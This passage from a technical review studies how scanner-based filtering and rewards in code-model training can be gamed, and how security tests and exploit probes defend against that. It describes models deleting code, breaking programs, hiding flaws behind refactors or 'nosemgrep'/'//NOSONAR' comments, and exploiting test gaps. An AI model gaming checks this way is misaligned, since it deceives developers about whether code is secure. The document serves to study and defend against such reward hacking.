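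To catch other memory errors, a scanner must track when each block of memory is in use, since a program may release a block in one function and then use it in another. Scanners also have trouble with arithmetic errors. They missed nearly all of the overflowing size calculations that Blain and Noiseux tested.

*LLM-CSEC* (2025) ran CodeQL, Snyk Code and CodeShield on C and C++ programs from ten models. The tools reported different sets of weaknesses, partly because each has its own rules. CodeQL could analyze only files that compiled, and some didn't compile because of syntax errors or unsupported libraries. The choice of scanner therefore matters for these languages, but without an independent check of the programs, the comparison can't show how much each scanner missed.

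Results from Python provide little evidence about memory errors. Liu and colleagues had a model translate about 58,000 code samples into Python. Most of the samples came from vulnerability datasets in C, C++ and other languages, but CodeGuru confirmed vulnerabilities in only 3% of the translations. Many of the original flaws probably disappeared in translation. Only one of the nine papers on secure code generation that Firouzi and Ghafari surveyed lists C among its languages.

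### Missing rules and missing specifications

Scanners miss some flaws only because nobody has written a rule for them. Liu and colleagues used CodeGuru and CodeQL to identify weaknesses, and the vulnerable code they collected covers 90 of the 943 entries in MITRE's CWE catalogue, or about 10%. This figure understates coverage because the catalogue includes hardware weaknesses and many overlapping entries, and some of CodeGuru's 131 Python detectors have no CWE number.

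A scanner can have a rule for a weakness and still miss instances of it. Liu and colleagues also gathered 8,005 Python samples from projects as they stood just before developers fixed a publicly reported vulnerability. CodeGuru flagged 1,934 of them, or 24%. Its recall may be higher, because a fix often touches files that were never vulnerable. But some of its alerts may concern a different flaw from the one the developers fixed, which would make its recall lower.

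Better rules can recover much of what scanners miss. Melo and colleagues gave language models the OWASP benchmark's correct answers and had them rewrite CodeQL's rules. The best version raised CodeQL's F1 score on the benchmark from 0.30 to 0.70. The analysis engine stayed the same, so the original rules were the main limit. But 0.70 was the best of nine attempts and was measured on the same files that guided the changes, so the new rules would probably do worse on unfamiliar code.

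Their own system started with no rules and had no access to the answers. Its rules reached an average F1 of 0.74 over eight runs, with a recall of 73%. In a small trial on real projects, the rules detected 10 of 19 vulnerabilities that appeared after the rules were written. They found all four in the text converter mistune and none in several other projects, including the machine-learning library Keras. All 19 were injection, cross-site scripting or path-traversal flaws, so the trial did not test whether new rules can find missing authorization.

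Scanners face a firmer limit with that kind of flaw because their verdicts depend only on the code they read. Suppose `show_invoice` is secure if every member may see every record and vulnerable otherwise. A scanner that reads only that function gives the same verdict in both cases, so it must be wrong in one. Adding rules can't change this unless they include the missing requirement.

A company can specify who may do what in its own software, for example with a scanner rule that every function under `/invoices` must call the company's ownership check. A self-training set may contain thousands of unrelated tasks, most of which don't specify this. The model's developer would have to write the requirements task by task, as scanner rules or security tests.

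## Why fewer alerts can leave code no safer

A scanner's blind spots matter more once its results affect what a model writes. A model that repairs its own flagged code, or trains on code that passed a scanner, usually triggers fewer alerts. It may have fixed the flaws, or it may have written no code, broken the program, switched to an unsafe form that the scanner doesn't recognize, or added a comment that makes the scanner skip a line.

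### Empty programs

A model rewarded only for clean scans can learn to write no code at all, as Liu and colleagues found with PurpCode. In early experiments with REAL, Yao and colleagues rewarded a model only for code that their analyzer did not flag, and the model learned to produce empty programs or bare comments.

Models can also return an empty program even when they aren't being trained with rewards. In *Lightweight Yet Secure*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained small models to repair scripts in PowerShell, a language that Windows administrators use for automation. They made the training data by having GPT-4o repair 26,579 scripts that Microsoft's PSScriptAnalyzer had flagged, then compared 50 of the repairs with the originals by hand. Of these, 48 kept the original script's function, and the other two were empty scripts that passed the scanner.

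One of the two originals was an administrative script several hundred lines long. Its two minor problems were abbreviated command names and comparisons with null on the wrong side. GPT-4o deleted the whole script. The other original was a one-line script that created an object insecurely. GPT-4o removed the line instead of replacing it.

At that rate, about 1,000 of the 26,579 repairs would be empty, though with a sample of only 50 the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 300 to 3,600. Zhang and colleagues treated them as noise that would have little effect on training. That may be right for a set this large, and a simple length check would remove them.

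### Broken programs

Semgrep flags the server address that BaxBench requires, which is the clearest example of an alert that leads models to break working code. The models that Lunghi and colleagues tested removed the required setting in 79 of 83 cases.

For DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, steering lowered the share of applications flagged from 34.1% to 3.6%, and FDSP with Semgrep lowered it to zero. But the share of applications that worked and raised no alert barely rose, from 43.3% to 44.8% with steering and to 44.0% with FDSP. Nearly all the alerts that disappeared were on applications that stopped working.

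The exploit results also make the steered code look safer than it is. With steering, exploits broke into 22.2% of applications, down from 32.1%, partly because an exploit can't reach a server that accepts connections only from its own machine. But the share of applications that both worked and withstood every exploit also fell, from 38.9% to 28.6%.

Lunghi and colleagues point out that human developers tend to ignore false alarms, which at least leaves the code intact. Models are more likely to change the code in response, though they don't always. Many of the tasks required a request to a computed web address, and when Semgrep flagged one, DeepSeek-V4.1-flash kept the behavior in 53.4% of cases.

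### Flaws that remain after the alert is gone

A repair can also clear the alert and keep the program working without making it secure, for example by splitting an unsafe SQL query across two functions.

Lunghi and colleagues counted how often steering ended with a working program that no longer triggered the rule but was still insecure. Depending on the model, this happened in 8.6% to 12.1% of the RiskyPy cases where a rule had interrupted generation. Models probably evaded the rule less often than that, because the count includes programs in which the model fixed the flagged flaw but an unrelated one remained.

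*Preserve the Vulnerability, Break the Alert* (Cao, Ding and Xu, 2026) directly tested scanner evasion on real vulnerabilities in JavaScript packages. When asked to clear a CodeQL alert while keeping the flaw, Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded within three attempts on 26.2% of 172 flagged data flows. It cleared none when it refactored the same functions without being told about the alert.

The model was told to keep the flaw, so 26.2% doesn't measure how often ordinary repairs fail. The result does show that a flagged program often has an ordinary-looking variant with the same flaw and no alert. A pipeline that stops at the first clean scan can't distinguish such a variant from a real fix. Some commercial tools have the same problem. According to Cao and colleagues, GitHub counts a suggestion from Copilot Autofix, its tool for repairing CodeQL alerts, as successful if the alert is gone, no new alert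 appears and the tests still pass.

### Suppression comments

Many scanners let developers turn off an alert from inside the code, which is useful for known false alarms. *Where AI Vulnerability Discovery Harnesses Go Quiet* (2026), a study of tools that use scanners and language models to find vulnerabilities, gives an example from Cisco's ai-deep-sast. The tool runs Semgrep and flags `return eval(data)` but not `return eval(data) # nosemgrep`, though both lines run whatever code is in `data`. Its reports don't list or count the suppressed alerts.

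When told to, models do write comments that suppress scanner alerts. *CodeCureAgent* (2025) describes an agent that handles alerts from the scanner SonarQube in Java projects. The agent first checks whether each alert is real and is told to suppress those it judges false, preferably by adding `//NOSONAR` to the line. That comment turns off every alert on the line, so it could also hide a real flaw there.

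It is less clear how often models add suppression comments without being told. Models learn from public code that contains such comments, so they probably write one occasionally. A scanner gate would accept a program with the comment and reject an otherwise identical one without it, so the next model would write the comment more often.

This problem is easy to prevent. Semgrep ignores suppression comments when run with `--disable-nosem`, and raptor, another tool in the same study, already uses this option. A developer could also discard any program that contains such a comment.

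### What the tests can catch

Requiring programs to pass both the tests and the scanner excludes empty programs, because they fail any meaningful test. It also excludes broken programs if the tests cover the part that broke. BaxBench's tests connect to each server from outside its container, so they fail if the server listens on the wrong address. Unit tests that called the application's functions directly would still pass.

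Many test suites have gaps. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) tested whether language models could write patches that passed a task's tests but behaved differently from the correct patch. On 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 22.4% and the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 57.8%. These models were looking for gaps, so a model trying to solve the task should produce fewer such patches.

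It also matters how a pipeline combines the two checks. REAL uses the reward

reward = α · s + (1 − α) · t

where s is 1 if the analyzer finds no problem and 0 otherwise, t is the share of unit tests passed, and α sets the balance. Code that doesn't run gets −1. With α at one half, a program that runs, fails every test and raises no alert gets 0.5, the same as a vulnerable program that passes every test. A filter that requires both checks would reject both programs.

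Tests don't help against evasion or suppression comments, because those programs work.

### Filtering compared with reinforcement learning

Both filtering and reinforcement learning can make code that evades the scanner more common, but reinforcement learning usually has a larger effect. Filtering removes flagged programs, so programs with flaws the scanner misses make up a larger share of those left. If the model copies its training set exactly, that share stops rising after the first round.

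A filter that only drops programs selects from code the model wrote without seeing the alert. The plain refactoring that Cao and colleagues tested was also done without seeing the alert, and it never cleared one. In repair, the model sees the alert and often gets several attempts. In the same experiment, deliberate evasion succeeded 13.6% of the time with one attempt, 21.1% with two and 26.2% with three.

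In reinforcement learning, the model writes new programs after every update, so it can build on an evasion that worked earlier. The size of each update also depends on how rare success is. PurpCode uses a method called GRPO, in which the model writes a group of n answers to each prompt. An answer with reward r gets the advantage

A = (r − mean) / (standard deviation)

where the mean and standard deviation are those of the group's rewards. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If k of the n answers get a reward of 1 and the rest get 0, each rewarded answer has an advantage of √((n − k)/k). With eight answers, that is 1 if four succeed and about 2.6 if only one does.

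Reinforcement learning therefore reinforces an evasive program most strongly on tasks where every honest attempt fails. A filter would keep that program too, but with the same weight as any other training example. *Kevin* (2025), which used reinforcement learning to train models to write code for graphics processors, describes this effect. When a small model couldn't write correct programs, programs that cheated by calling the reference solution were probably the only ones to earn a reward, and training reinforced them disproportionately.

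Zhang and colleagues used both methods in one study. They found that 4% of the repairs they checked for the fine-tuning set were empty. During reinforcement learning, some intermediate versions of the model deleted all or most of a script to remove its problems. Zhang and colleagues stopped the runs, inspected the outputs and changed the reward several times. The final version penalizes empty or unreadable scripts and compares each repair with a reference repair, so the model no longer gains reward from large deletions. They don't report how often the deletions occurred, so the study can't show how much stronger the pressure to delete code was during reinforcement learning.

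Fine-tuning on filtered code differs from reinforcement learning in degree. Reinforcement learning often penalizes the model for moving too far from the original, and a strong enough penalty could leave the model less changed than fine-tuning would. Filtering has a practical advantage, though, because a developer can search the whole training set for empty programs and suppression comments before the model learns from it.

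### When the same scanner selects and scores

An evaluation is circular if it measures the result with the same scanner that selected the training data or supplied the reward. Suppose a model learned to write only the hand-labelled programs that Semgrep had not flagged. The flagged share would fall from 40% to zero, but the share that reviewers had labelled vulnerable would fall only from 39% to 30%.

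Evaluation is often circular because studies test a model with the same tool they used in training. *SecureCodeRL* (2026), a small pilot study, penalizes Bandit alerts during training and uses Bandit as its main security measure. Yao and colleagues use their own detector for both purposes. Zhang and colleagues use PSScriptAnalyzer to label the training data, calculate part of the reward and decide whether a repair succeeded. By that measure, reinforcement learning raised the success rate of their smaller model from 77.6% to 86.6%, but it doesn't show whether the repaired scripts still do what they did before. PurpCode's evaluation also relied partly on CodeGuru, as noted earlier.

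Scoring a model with the same scanner used in its training is circular, but it still has some use. If alerts don't fall even on that scanner, the training probably didn't work. But a fall in alerts can't show how much safer the code became.

Scoring with a second scanner helps only partly. Lunghi and colleagues guided models with Semgrep and found that Bandit's alerts also fell, but they considered this weak evidence because the two scanners share rules for the most common patterns. Even scanners with different designs can miss the same code. In the cases where Cao and colleagues could compare CodeQL with two other analyzers, 53% of the rewrites that evaded CodeQL also evaded the other two.

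Security scores can fall sharply when an evaluation requires more than one clean scan. *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* (2026) re-evaluated several methods for securing model-written code, with functional tests and multiple analyzers. CodeQL alone rated 54.6% of the programs from SafeCoder, a training method, as secure, but only 10.2% worked and passed every analyzer. The share fell from 66.3% to 7.0% for Sven, another training method, and from 98.5% to 15.5% for PromSec, which rewrites prompts. Between 37% and 60% of all the outputs didn't work, and the analyzers were especially likely to rate these broken programs as secure. These totals don't show how much of the drop came from flaws that CodeQL had missed, because the stricter evaluation added the tests and the other analyzers together.

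### Twelve gains by the scanners' count, two by the judge's

Lunghi and colleagues scored the same programs with two scanners and with a model judge. For three models on RiskyPy, they compared plain generation with four methods that use alerts. Two were versions of the repair loop FDSP, one with Bandit and one with Semgrep. The others were steering and Comment, which inserts the alert into the unfinished program as a code comment. The table shows changes from plain generation in percentage points, with asterisks marking statistically significant ones. "Clean" is the share of tasks with a working program that neither scanner flags, and "secure" is the share with a working program that the model judge rates as secure.

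| | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, clean | Secure | DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, clean | Secure | Qwen2.5-72B, clean | Secure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDSP with Bandit | +27.4* | −4.1 | +43.8* | +13.7* | +27.9* | −4.1 |
| FDSP with Semgrep | +28.8* | −4.1 | +48.4* | +9.1 | +29.7* | −4.6 |
| Comment | +24.7* | 0.0 | +12.3* | −6.8 | +28.8* | +0.5 |
| Steering | +21.9* | −2.7 | +47.0* | +11.9* | +25.1* | −4.1 |

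The share of clean, working programs rose significantly in all 12 comparisons, but the share of secure, working programs did so in only two, both with DeepSeek-V4.1-flash. RiskyPy has only 73 tasks and its judge makes mistakes, so the study could have missed some real gains. It is unlikely to have missed large ones, though, because seven of the other ten changes were negative.

Lunghi and colleagues suggest that optimizing against a scanner can sometimes hide vulnerabilities without fixing them. False alarms are a simpler explanation for much of the gap. In their plain-generation results, about 45% of DeepSeek-V4.1-flash's attempts were working programs that the judge considered secure but a scanner flagged. Clearing only those alerts would raise the "clean" figure by about 45 points and leave the "secure" figure unchanged.

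The study also tested a method in which the model criticizes and revises its own code without a scanner. For DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, this raised the clean share by 16.4 points and the secure share by 11.0, and both gains were significant. The gain in clean programs was 1.5 times the gain in secure ones, while the ratio was about three for FDSP with Bandit and four for steering. For this model, alert counts overstated the security gain far more when the method used the scanner's alerts.

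In these experiments, the models received alerts while writing or repairing a program, but their weights stayed the same. The results therefore apply most directly to the repair step of a self-training pipeline. They don't show whether a retrained model would learn safer habits from many examples or learn to avoid alerts, though either might happen.

### What a training study should report

A study that claims a scanner gate made a model safer should at minimum report results from an independent oracle, such as security tests, live exploits or experts who don't see the scanner's verdicts. *Understanding and Improving Model Editing for Secure Code Generation* (2026), which evaluates a different way of changing a model, partly meets this standard. It scores security with CodeQL but calls the result a proxy, and it adds a manual check of 40 outputs, half of them flagged by CodeQL, and a benchmark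 that also uses SonarQube. A manual check that small can reveal serious problems but can't measure the rate of missed flaws. Even if all 20 unflagged outputs were secure, as many as 14% of all unflagged programs could be vulnerable.

The study should also give a joint score, the share of all tasks for which the model writes a program that both works and is secure. With steering, the share of Qwen2.5-Coder-14B's RiskyPy programs that the judge considered secure rose from 47.9% to 57.5%, but the share that both worked and were secure fell from 31.5% to 28.8%. A joint score can rise just because the model gets better at programming, so the study should also report the share of working programs that are vulnerable.

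Finally, the study needs a control model trained on programs that passed the tests but were chosen without the scanner. Comparing the retrained model only with its starting point would mix the effect of the scanner with the effect of self-training in general. The control's training set should have the same number of programs for each task as the scanner-filtered set, because the scanner removes far more programs from some tasks than from others. Any difference between the two models would then come from the scanner or from random variation between training runs.

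That difference may be small. If both models copied their training data exactly, Semgrep's error rates on the hand-labelled programs would imply that 39% of the control model's programs were vulnerable, compared with 30% for the model trained on scanner-filtered code. A study would need about 430 working programs from each model, one per task, to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, though comparing the models task by task could reduce the number. The three benchmarks that Lunghi and colleagues used have 297 tasks in total.

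## Adding security tests and language-model reviewers to the scanner

A language model that reviews a scanner's alerts can keep many of the secure programs that the filter would otherwise discard. A developer who wants to catch flaws that raise no alert must also check every program, either with a classifier trained to recognize vulnerable code or with tests that attack the program while it runs.

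### Reviewing the alerts

With alert review, the scanner runs as before, and a language model then reads each flagged program and its alert. The gate drops the program only if the model classifies the alert as real.

Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues (2025), in *ZeroFalse*, give an example of a false alarm from the Java edition of the OWASP Benchmark. Shortened and translated into Python, it works like this:

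```python
items = ["safe", param, "moresafe"]      # param comes from a web request
items.pop(0)
sql = "INSERT INTO users VALUES ('foo', '" + items[1] + "')"
```

CodeQL reports SQL injection because untrusted text enters the list and text from the list enters the query. But after `pop` removes the first item, `items[1]` is always the fixed string "moresafe". A model that tracks the positions can dismiss the alert.

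ZeroFalse gives the language model CodeQL's data-flow trace, the surrounding functions and guidance on the type of weakness. On CodeQL alerts from seven open-source projects, GPT-5 reached an F1 score of 0.955 with a recall of 91%. Almost every alert it upheld was therefore real, but it dismissed about 9% of the real ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro had an F1 score of only 0.372 on those projects, despite scoring 0.910 on the synthetic OWASP programs, so the choice of model matters, and a good result on synthetic code is a poor basis for making it.

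Ameen, Alam and Islam (2026), in *QASecClaw*, had the model Qwen 3.5 Plus review Semgrep's alerts on all 2,740 programs in the Java benchmark, of which 1,415 are vulnerable. If a gate dropped every program with a remaining alert, the review would have these effects:

| | Semgrep alone | Semgrep with review |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable programs dropped | 1,273 | 1,233 |
| Secure programs dropped | 560 | 64 |
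| Programs kept | 907 | 1,443 |
| Vulnerable programs among those kept | 142 (15.7%) | 182 (12.6%) |

The review removed 88.6% of the false alarms and 3.1% of the correct ones. Used as a filter, it would keep 496 more secure programs and 40 more vulnerable ones than the scanner alone. The training set would therefore contain more vulnerable programs, though they would make up a smaller share of it.

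Of the 40 vulnerable programs that the reviewer wrongly cleared, 33 had trust boundary violations, in which a program stores untrusted data where other code expects trusted data. Whether that is a flaw depends on how the rest of the application uses the data. A developer could skip the review for such categories and drop every program the scanner flags for them.

The benchmark probably overstates how well both tools perform. Its programs are synthetic, and because they are public, the reviewing model may have seen them in training. Semgrep's 90% recall is also unusually high, given its F1 score of only 0.19 on the benchmark's Python edition.

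In *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs*, Du, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested language-model reviewers on 433 alerts from Tencent's advertising software. Developers had judged 328 of the alerts false and 105 real. With a simple prompt, four models dismissed only 26% to 52% of the false alarms, along with 16% to 38% of the real bugs. LLM4PFA, an earlier method by some of the same researchers, also checks whether the program can reach the reported error. It dismissed 94% to 98% of the false alarms and 12% to 25% of the real bugs.

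The models were older ones, such as GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4, and the alerts concerned null pointers, array bounds and division by zero, so the rates may not apply to injection flaws. Still, they suggest that a reviewer can wrongly dismiss a far larger share of real flaws than the 3.1% in the OWASP result.

Even a perfect reviewer can't find a flaw that the scanner missed, because the reviewer sees only flagged programs. If the scanner has recall R and the reviewer upholds a share k of the correct alerts, their combined recall is k · R, which is never higher than R. Among the hand-labelled programs, 30% of those that Semgrep accepted were vulnerable. A perfect reviewer would lower that share to 23%, but only by returning wrongly flagged secure programs to the set.

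### A classifier for every program

In *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model*, Wu, Du and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier that could judge every program, whether or not a scanner had flagged it. They built it for SecCoderX, their method for training models to write safer code. The classifier takes a piece of code and the name of one weakness to look for, and decides whether the code is vulnerable. To train it, they fine-tuned the open model Qwen3-8B on about 37,000 code samples with security analyses written by GPT-4.1, then used reinforcement learning to reward correct verdicts.

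Wu and colleagues compared it with static analyzers on four collections of labelled code and found the analyzers slower and less accurate on comparable hardware. The classifier had these scores:

| Collection | Precision | Recall | F1 | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrimeVul | 50.3% | 80.7% | 0.620 | 80% |
| SVEN | 57.9% | 84.0% | 0.686 | 61% |
| ProSec | 56.6% | 89.2% | 0.693 | 68% |
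| R2Vul | 72.7% | 71.0% | 0.718 | 27% |

The false-positive rates are calculated by assuming that half the samples in each collection are vulnerable, as they would be in matched pairs of code from before and after a fix. On such a collection, a tool that flagged everything would score 0.667. The classifier falls below that on PrimeVul and barely exceeds it on SVEN and ProSec. It does best on R2Vul, but its training included other data from R2Vul. The ProSec data comes from *PROSEC*, where a static analyzer supplied the labels, so a high score there partly reflects agreement with a scanner.

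The analyzers' lower F1 scores don't necessarily make them worse filters, because on balanced data F1 favours tools that flag a lot. With the error rates from the hand-labelled study, CodeQL would have an F1 of 0.47 on a balanced collection, yet it flags vulnerable programs at three times the rate of secure ones. On SVEN, the classifier flags vulnerable programs at about 1.4 times the rate of secure ones.

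The classifier's value as a filter depends on which of these error rates applies. Suppose it filtered 1,000 programs like the hand-labelled ones, 39% of them vulnerable. With its SVEN rates, it would keep 300 programs, 21% of them vulnerable. That share is lower than Semgrep's 30%, but Semgrep keeps about twice as many programs. With its PrimeVul rates, the classifier would keep only 199 programs, 38% of them vulnerable, so it would discard most of the training data and leave the vulnerable share almost unchanged.

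The programs that the classifier wrongly accepts are likely to be ones that look careful. It only reads the source, so a check that appears sound but doesn't work, like the regular expression in the open-redirect example, could lead it to accept a vulnerable program. It can also give the right label for the wrong reason. Wu and colleagues reproduce its analysis of a TensorFlow function that can write outside an array. The classifier correctly labels the function vulnerable, but its analysis wrongly places the write before the check on the batch number's upper limit. The more likely flaw is that nothing rejects a negative batch number.

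In self-training, most tasks don't come with a named weakness for the classifier to look for. Without that hint, the classifier's average F1 fell from 0.679 to 0.640. Running it once for each plausible weakness would restore the hint, but each extra run adds another chance of rejecting a secure program.

### Security tests

Where a functional test checks that a program does what it should, a security test takes the attacker's part and checks that it doesn't do what it shouldn't. For `find_user`, one line is enough:

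```python
assert find_user(cursor, "' OR '1'='1") == []
```

The version that joins strings fails this test, and it would still fail if it split the query across two functions or included a comment that silenced Semgrep. Security tests are therefore much harder to evade than a scanner.

Security tests can also detect flaws that depend on what the program is for. A test of `show_invoice` could log in as one customer, request another customer's invoice and check that the program refuses. Whoever writes the test has to know that invoices are private.

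That knowledge is expensive to supply for thousands of tasks. *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (Le, Jang and colleagues, 2026) describes writing diverse security tests by hand as costly but gives no figure. Wu and colleagues decided against even functional tests for their 24,000 training prompts because of the cost. As a rough estimate, if writing tests for one task takes an hour at $60, tests for 1,000 tasks cost $60,000. With ten programs per task, that is $6 per program, and less if the developer reuses the tests in later rounds.

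A language model could write the tests, but it would have to predict the correct result of each attack. Le and colleagues tried this in a repair experiment on CWEval, a benchmark of 119 security-sensitive tasks in five languages. One model wrote security tests with expected results, and the coding model revised its programs to pass them. After five rounds, the share of programs that passed these tests rose by 11.8 percentage points. But the share that passed the benchmark's own functional and security tests, which neither model saw, fell by 1.7 points.

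### Generated exploit probes

Le and colleagues propose FALCON, a system in which an attacking model writes short scripts, called probes, that call a function with hostile input. A sandbox runs the probes and records what happens, including return values, errors and attempted commands. A separate verifier then decides whether the record shows a violation, so the attacking model isn't asked for expected results.

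A probe can produce false evidence, for instance by replacing the function it is meant to attack or by reading a secret file itself and reporting a leak. FALCON discards such probes, along with any that never reach the function. In experiments on whole repositories, it discarded 11% of 24,515 probes. If no valid probe remains, FALCON reports that it has no evidence, and a training filter should not count that as a pass.

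The verifier first looks for crashes, then applies 21 fixed detectors. The SQL injection detector checks whether the attack string appears in the text of the query instead of being passed separately as a value. A language model judges the remaining cases using only the record, not the code.

Le and colleagues tested the verifier with CWEval's own attack inputs. The crash check and detectors recognized 97% of the violations and raised false alarms in 2% of the safe cases. On the same benchmark, CodeQL had a recall of 34% and a false-positive rate of 18%. GPT-5.2, judging the source code, had a recall of 72% but flagged 50% of the secure programs. Programs appear to be much easier to judge by their behavior when run than by their source code.

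The 97% is not FALCON's recall as a filter, though, because the benchmark supplied the attacks. A filter has to find them itself. When GPT-5.4 attacked its own programs, the share of tasks with a confirmed violation depended on how many probes it was asked to write:

| Probes requested per target | Tasks flagged |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
| 2–5 | 27% |
| 5–10 | 36% |
| 10–20 | 40% |

A single probe flagged half as many tasks as 10 to 20 probes did, and the share of tasks flagged was still rising at the largest number of probes. The smaller open model GPT-OSS-20B levelled off at 17%, so a weak model that attacks its own code would probably miss many flaws. Telling GPT-5.4 the correct weakness didn't help, and telling it a wrong one cut the share from 27% to 17%.

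Probes improved the code when Le and colleagues used them to guide repairs. Over five rounds, the share of GPT-5.4 mini's programs that passed both kinds of hidden test rose from 61.3% to 86.6%. Repairs guided by CodeQL alerts raised the share by 6.7 points. Repairs guided by a language model judging the source did not raise it, although by the judge's own assessment there was a 16-point improvement.

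The gains were much smaller on SusVibes, a benchmark of 186 changes to whole Python repositories. The share of patches that met the security standard rose by 3 to 5 percentage points, from a starting level of 12% to 21%.

Some flaws, such as a login cookie made with a predictable random number generator, are also hard to detect from a single run. None of the 21 detectors directly targets weak randomness or fast password hashes, though FALCON's language-model judge might catch some cases. The detectors don't cover race conditions like the one in `withdraw` either.

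### Costs and requirements compared

| Addition | Flaws it can reach | Cost per program | Needs a specification for each task? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model review of alerts | None beyond the scanner's | 0.1 to 12 cents per alert | No |
| Trained classifier | Any it can recognize in the source | Probably under 1 cent | No, but a named weakness helps |
| Handwritten security tests | Those the author thought of, including missing permission checks | About $6 at ten programs per task | Yes |
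| Generated probes | Those a probe triggers and the verifier recognizes | Perhaps 5 cents, plus running time | Only for rules such as who may see a record |

The review costs come from Du and colleagues' measurements at Tencent, and the other figures are estimates. Le and colleagues list a cost of $1.227 per example for GPT-5.2 to judge source code, but each verdict used only about 1,600 tokens, so $1.227 is more likely the total for all 119 tasks, or about one cent each. Writing several probes takes more output than giving a single verdict, hence the guess of 5 cents.

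A developer can save money by writing the probes once per task and reusing them, as Le and colleagues did when they used FALCON in reinforcement learning. They warn that the model may then learn to resist only those attacks.

### A staged design for 10,000 programs

Suppose a model has written 10,000 programs that pass their functional tests, ten for each of 1,000 tasks, and 39% are vulnerable, as in the hand-labelled set. A developer could run the cheap checks first and save handwritten tests for the tasks that most need them:

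1. Semgrep scans everything, with its error rates from the hand-labelled set. It flags 2,106 vulnerable programs and 1,944 secure ones.
2. A language model reviews those 4,050 programs. Assume that it clears 90% of the secure ones and 15% of the vulnerable ones, which is closer to the Tencent results than to the OWASP ones.
3. Generated probes attack every program still in the set, including those the reviewer cleared. Assume that they expose half of the vulnerable programs and wrongly reject 10% of the secure ones.
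4. Engineers write security tests for 200 tasks that involve permissions, payments or secrets. Assume that these tasks contain 40% of the remaining vulnerable programs and 20% of the secure ones, and that the tests reject 80% of the former and 2% of the latter.

| After | Programs kept | Vulnerable | Secure | Vulnerable share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functional tests | 10,000 | 3,900 | 6,100 | 39% |
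| Scanner | 5,950 | 1,794 | 4,156 | 30% |
| Alert review | 8,016 | 2,110 | 5,906 | 26% |
| Probes | 6,370 | 1,055 | 5,315 | 17% |
| Security tests | 6,011 | 717 | 5,294 | 12% |

The final set is about as large as the one Semgrep alone would leave, but it has less than half as many vulnerable programs. The reviews cost roughly $40 at one cent each, the probes roughly $400 at 5 cents per probed program, and the handwritten tests roughly $12,000 at $60 per task. Removing a vulnerable program costs about 38 cents with the probes and about $36 with the tests. The tests are still worth considering because they can catch missing permission checks that probes may never find.

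The least certain assumption is that probes expose half of the vulnerable programs. Nobody has measured this for programs that a scanner has already filtered, and probes may be best at finding injection flaws, many of which Semgrep has already removed. If probes exposed a quarter of the vulnerable programs, the final vulnerable share would be 17%, and if they exposed three quarters, it would be 6%. The 10% loss of secure programs is also a guess. FALCON's full verifier wrongly flagged 2.7% of safe cases. At that rate, running seven probes per program could reject from 3% of secure programs, if the errors always fall on the same ones, to 18%, if the errors are independent.

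The design leaves out the classifier because, if it performed as it did on SVEN, it would discard 61% of the secure programs. A developer could instead use its verdicts to decide which programs get extra probes. A false alarm would then cost a few cents, but the program would not be dropped from the training data because of it.

Once security tests or probes help select the training data, they are no longer an independent check on the retrained model. The developer should therefore reserve some of the 200 tasks, and their tests, for evaluation only.

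## Results of training models on their own scanner-approved code

A scanner's error rates show how filtering changes a training set, but not how the retrained model behaves. Measuring the model's behavior requires the comparison described earlier, in which one copy of a model trains on its own programs that passed their tests and another copy trains only on those that also passed a scanner.

None of the five studies below fine-tuned a model in both of these ways, and possibly no published study has. Their main results also don't show whether security keeps improving over several rounds of self-training. The closest comparison is by Yao and colleagues, who used reinforcement learning to train the same models both with tests alone and with tests plus an analyzer.

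*Learn from Your Mistakes* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduced Tree-like Self-Play, which trains a model to prefer secure code written by people over its own continuations of that code. The other four studies appeared earlier.

| Study | Who wrote the training code | What checked it | Training method | Who judged security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues (PurpCode) | The model, with security hints | CodeGuru or tests, depending on the prompt | Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | CodeGuru, CodeQL and tests |
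| Xu and colleagues (ProSec) | The model, including its own repairs | A static analyzer | Preference pairs | Apparently the same analyzer |
| Chen and colleagues (Tree-like Self-Play) | People wrote the preferred code, the model the rejected code | No scanner | Preference pairs, over several iterations | CodeQL or a language model |
| Yao and colleagues (REAL) | The model | Tests and a purpose-built detector | Reinforcement learning | The same detector |
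| *SecureCodeRL* | The model | Tests and Bandit | Reinforcement learning | Bandit |

### Fine-tuning on answers that passed

PurpCode is the closest of the five to self-training with a scanner as the filter. Liu and colleagues ran their controlled experiments on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and repeated some of them on their main model, which has 32 billion parameters.

The scanner and the tests seem to have covered separate prompts, so the experiment shows the effect of training on a mix of scanner-approved and test-approved answers. Requiring every program to pass both checks would be a stricter filter.

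The published tables report the results of fine-tuning separately from those of the reinforcement learning that followed. The first four rows below give the percentage of answers rated secure, and the last two give the percentage of ordinary programming problems solved.

| Test (judge) | 14B, before | Fine-tuned | Final | 32B, before | Fine-tuned | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberSecEval (CodeGuru) | 64.9 | 68.2 | 76.6 | 64.8 | 68.5 | 80.8 |
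| Red-team prompts (CodeGuru) | 47.9 | 59.1 | 79.3 | 45.8 | 63.2 | 77.6 |
| CodeLMSec (CodeQL) | 39.6 | 54.7 | 98.4 | 29.2 | 71.4 | 94.8 |
| CWEval, Python tasks (tests and CodeQL) | 48.0 | 52.0 | 52.0 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 48.0 |
| HumanEval+ (functional tests) | 79.9 | 81.1 | 82.4 | 83.5 | 81.1 | 83.5 |
| MBPP+ (functional tests) | 68.5 | 64.0 | 66.4 | 75.1 | 74.9 | 74.1 |

Fine-tuning raised every score that depended on a scanner alone by 3.3 to 42.2 points, at both model sizes. In four of the six cases, reinforcement learning then added more than fine-tuning had. The effect on ordinary programming was small, and the largest change was a 4.5-point fall on MBPP+. Fine-tuning may also have been necessary for reinforcement learning to work. In a preliminary experiment, Liu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning without it was ineffective, because the untrained model couldn't write the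 safety reasoning that the method relies on.

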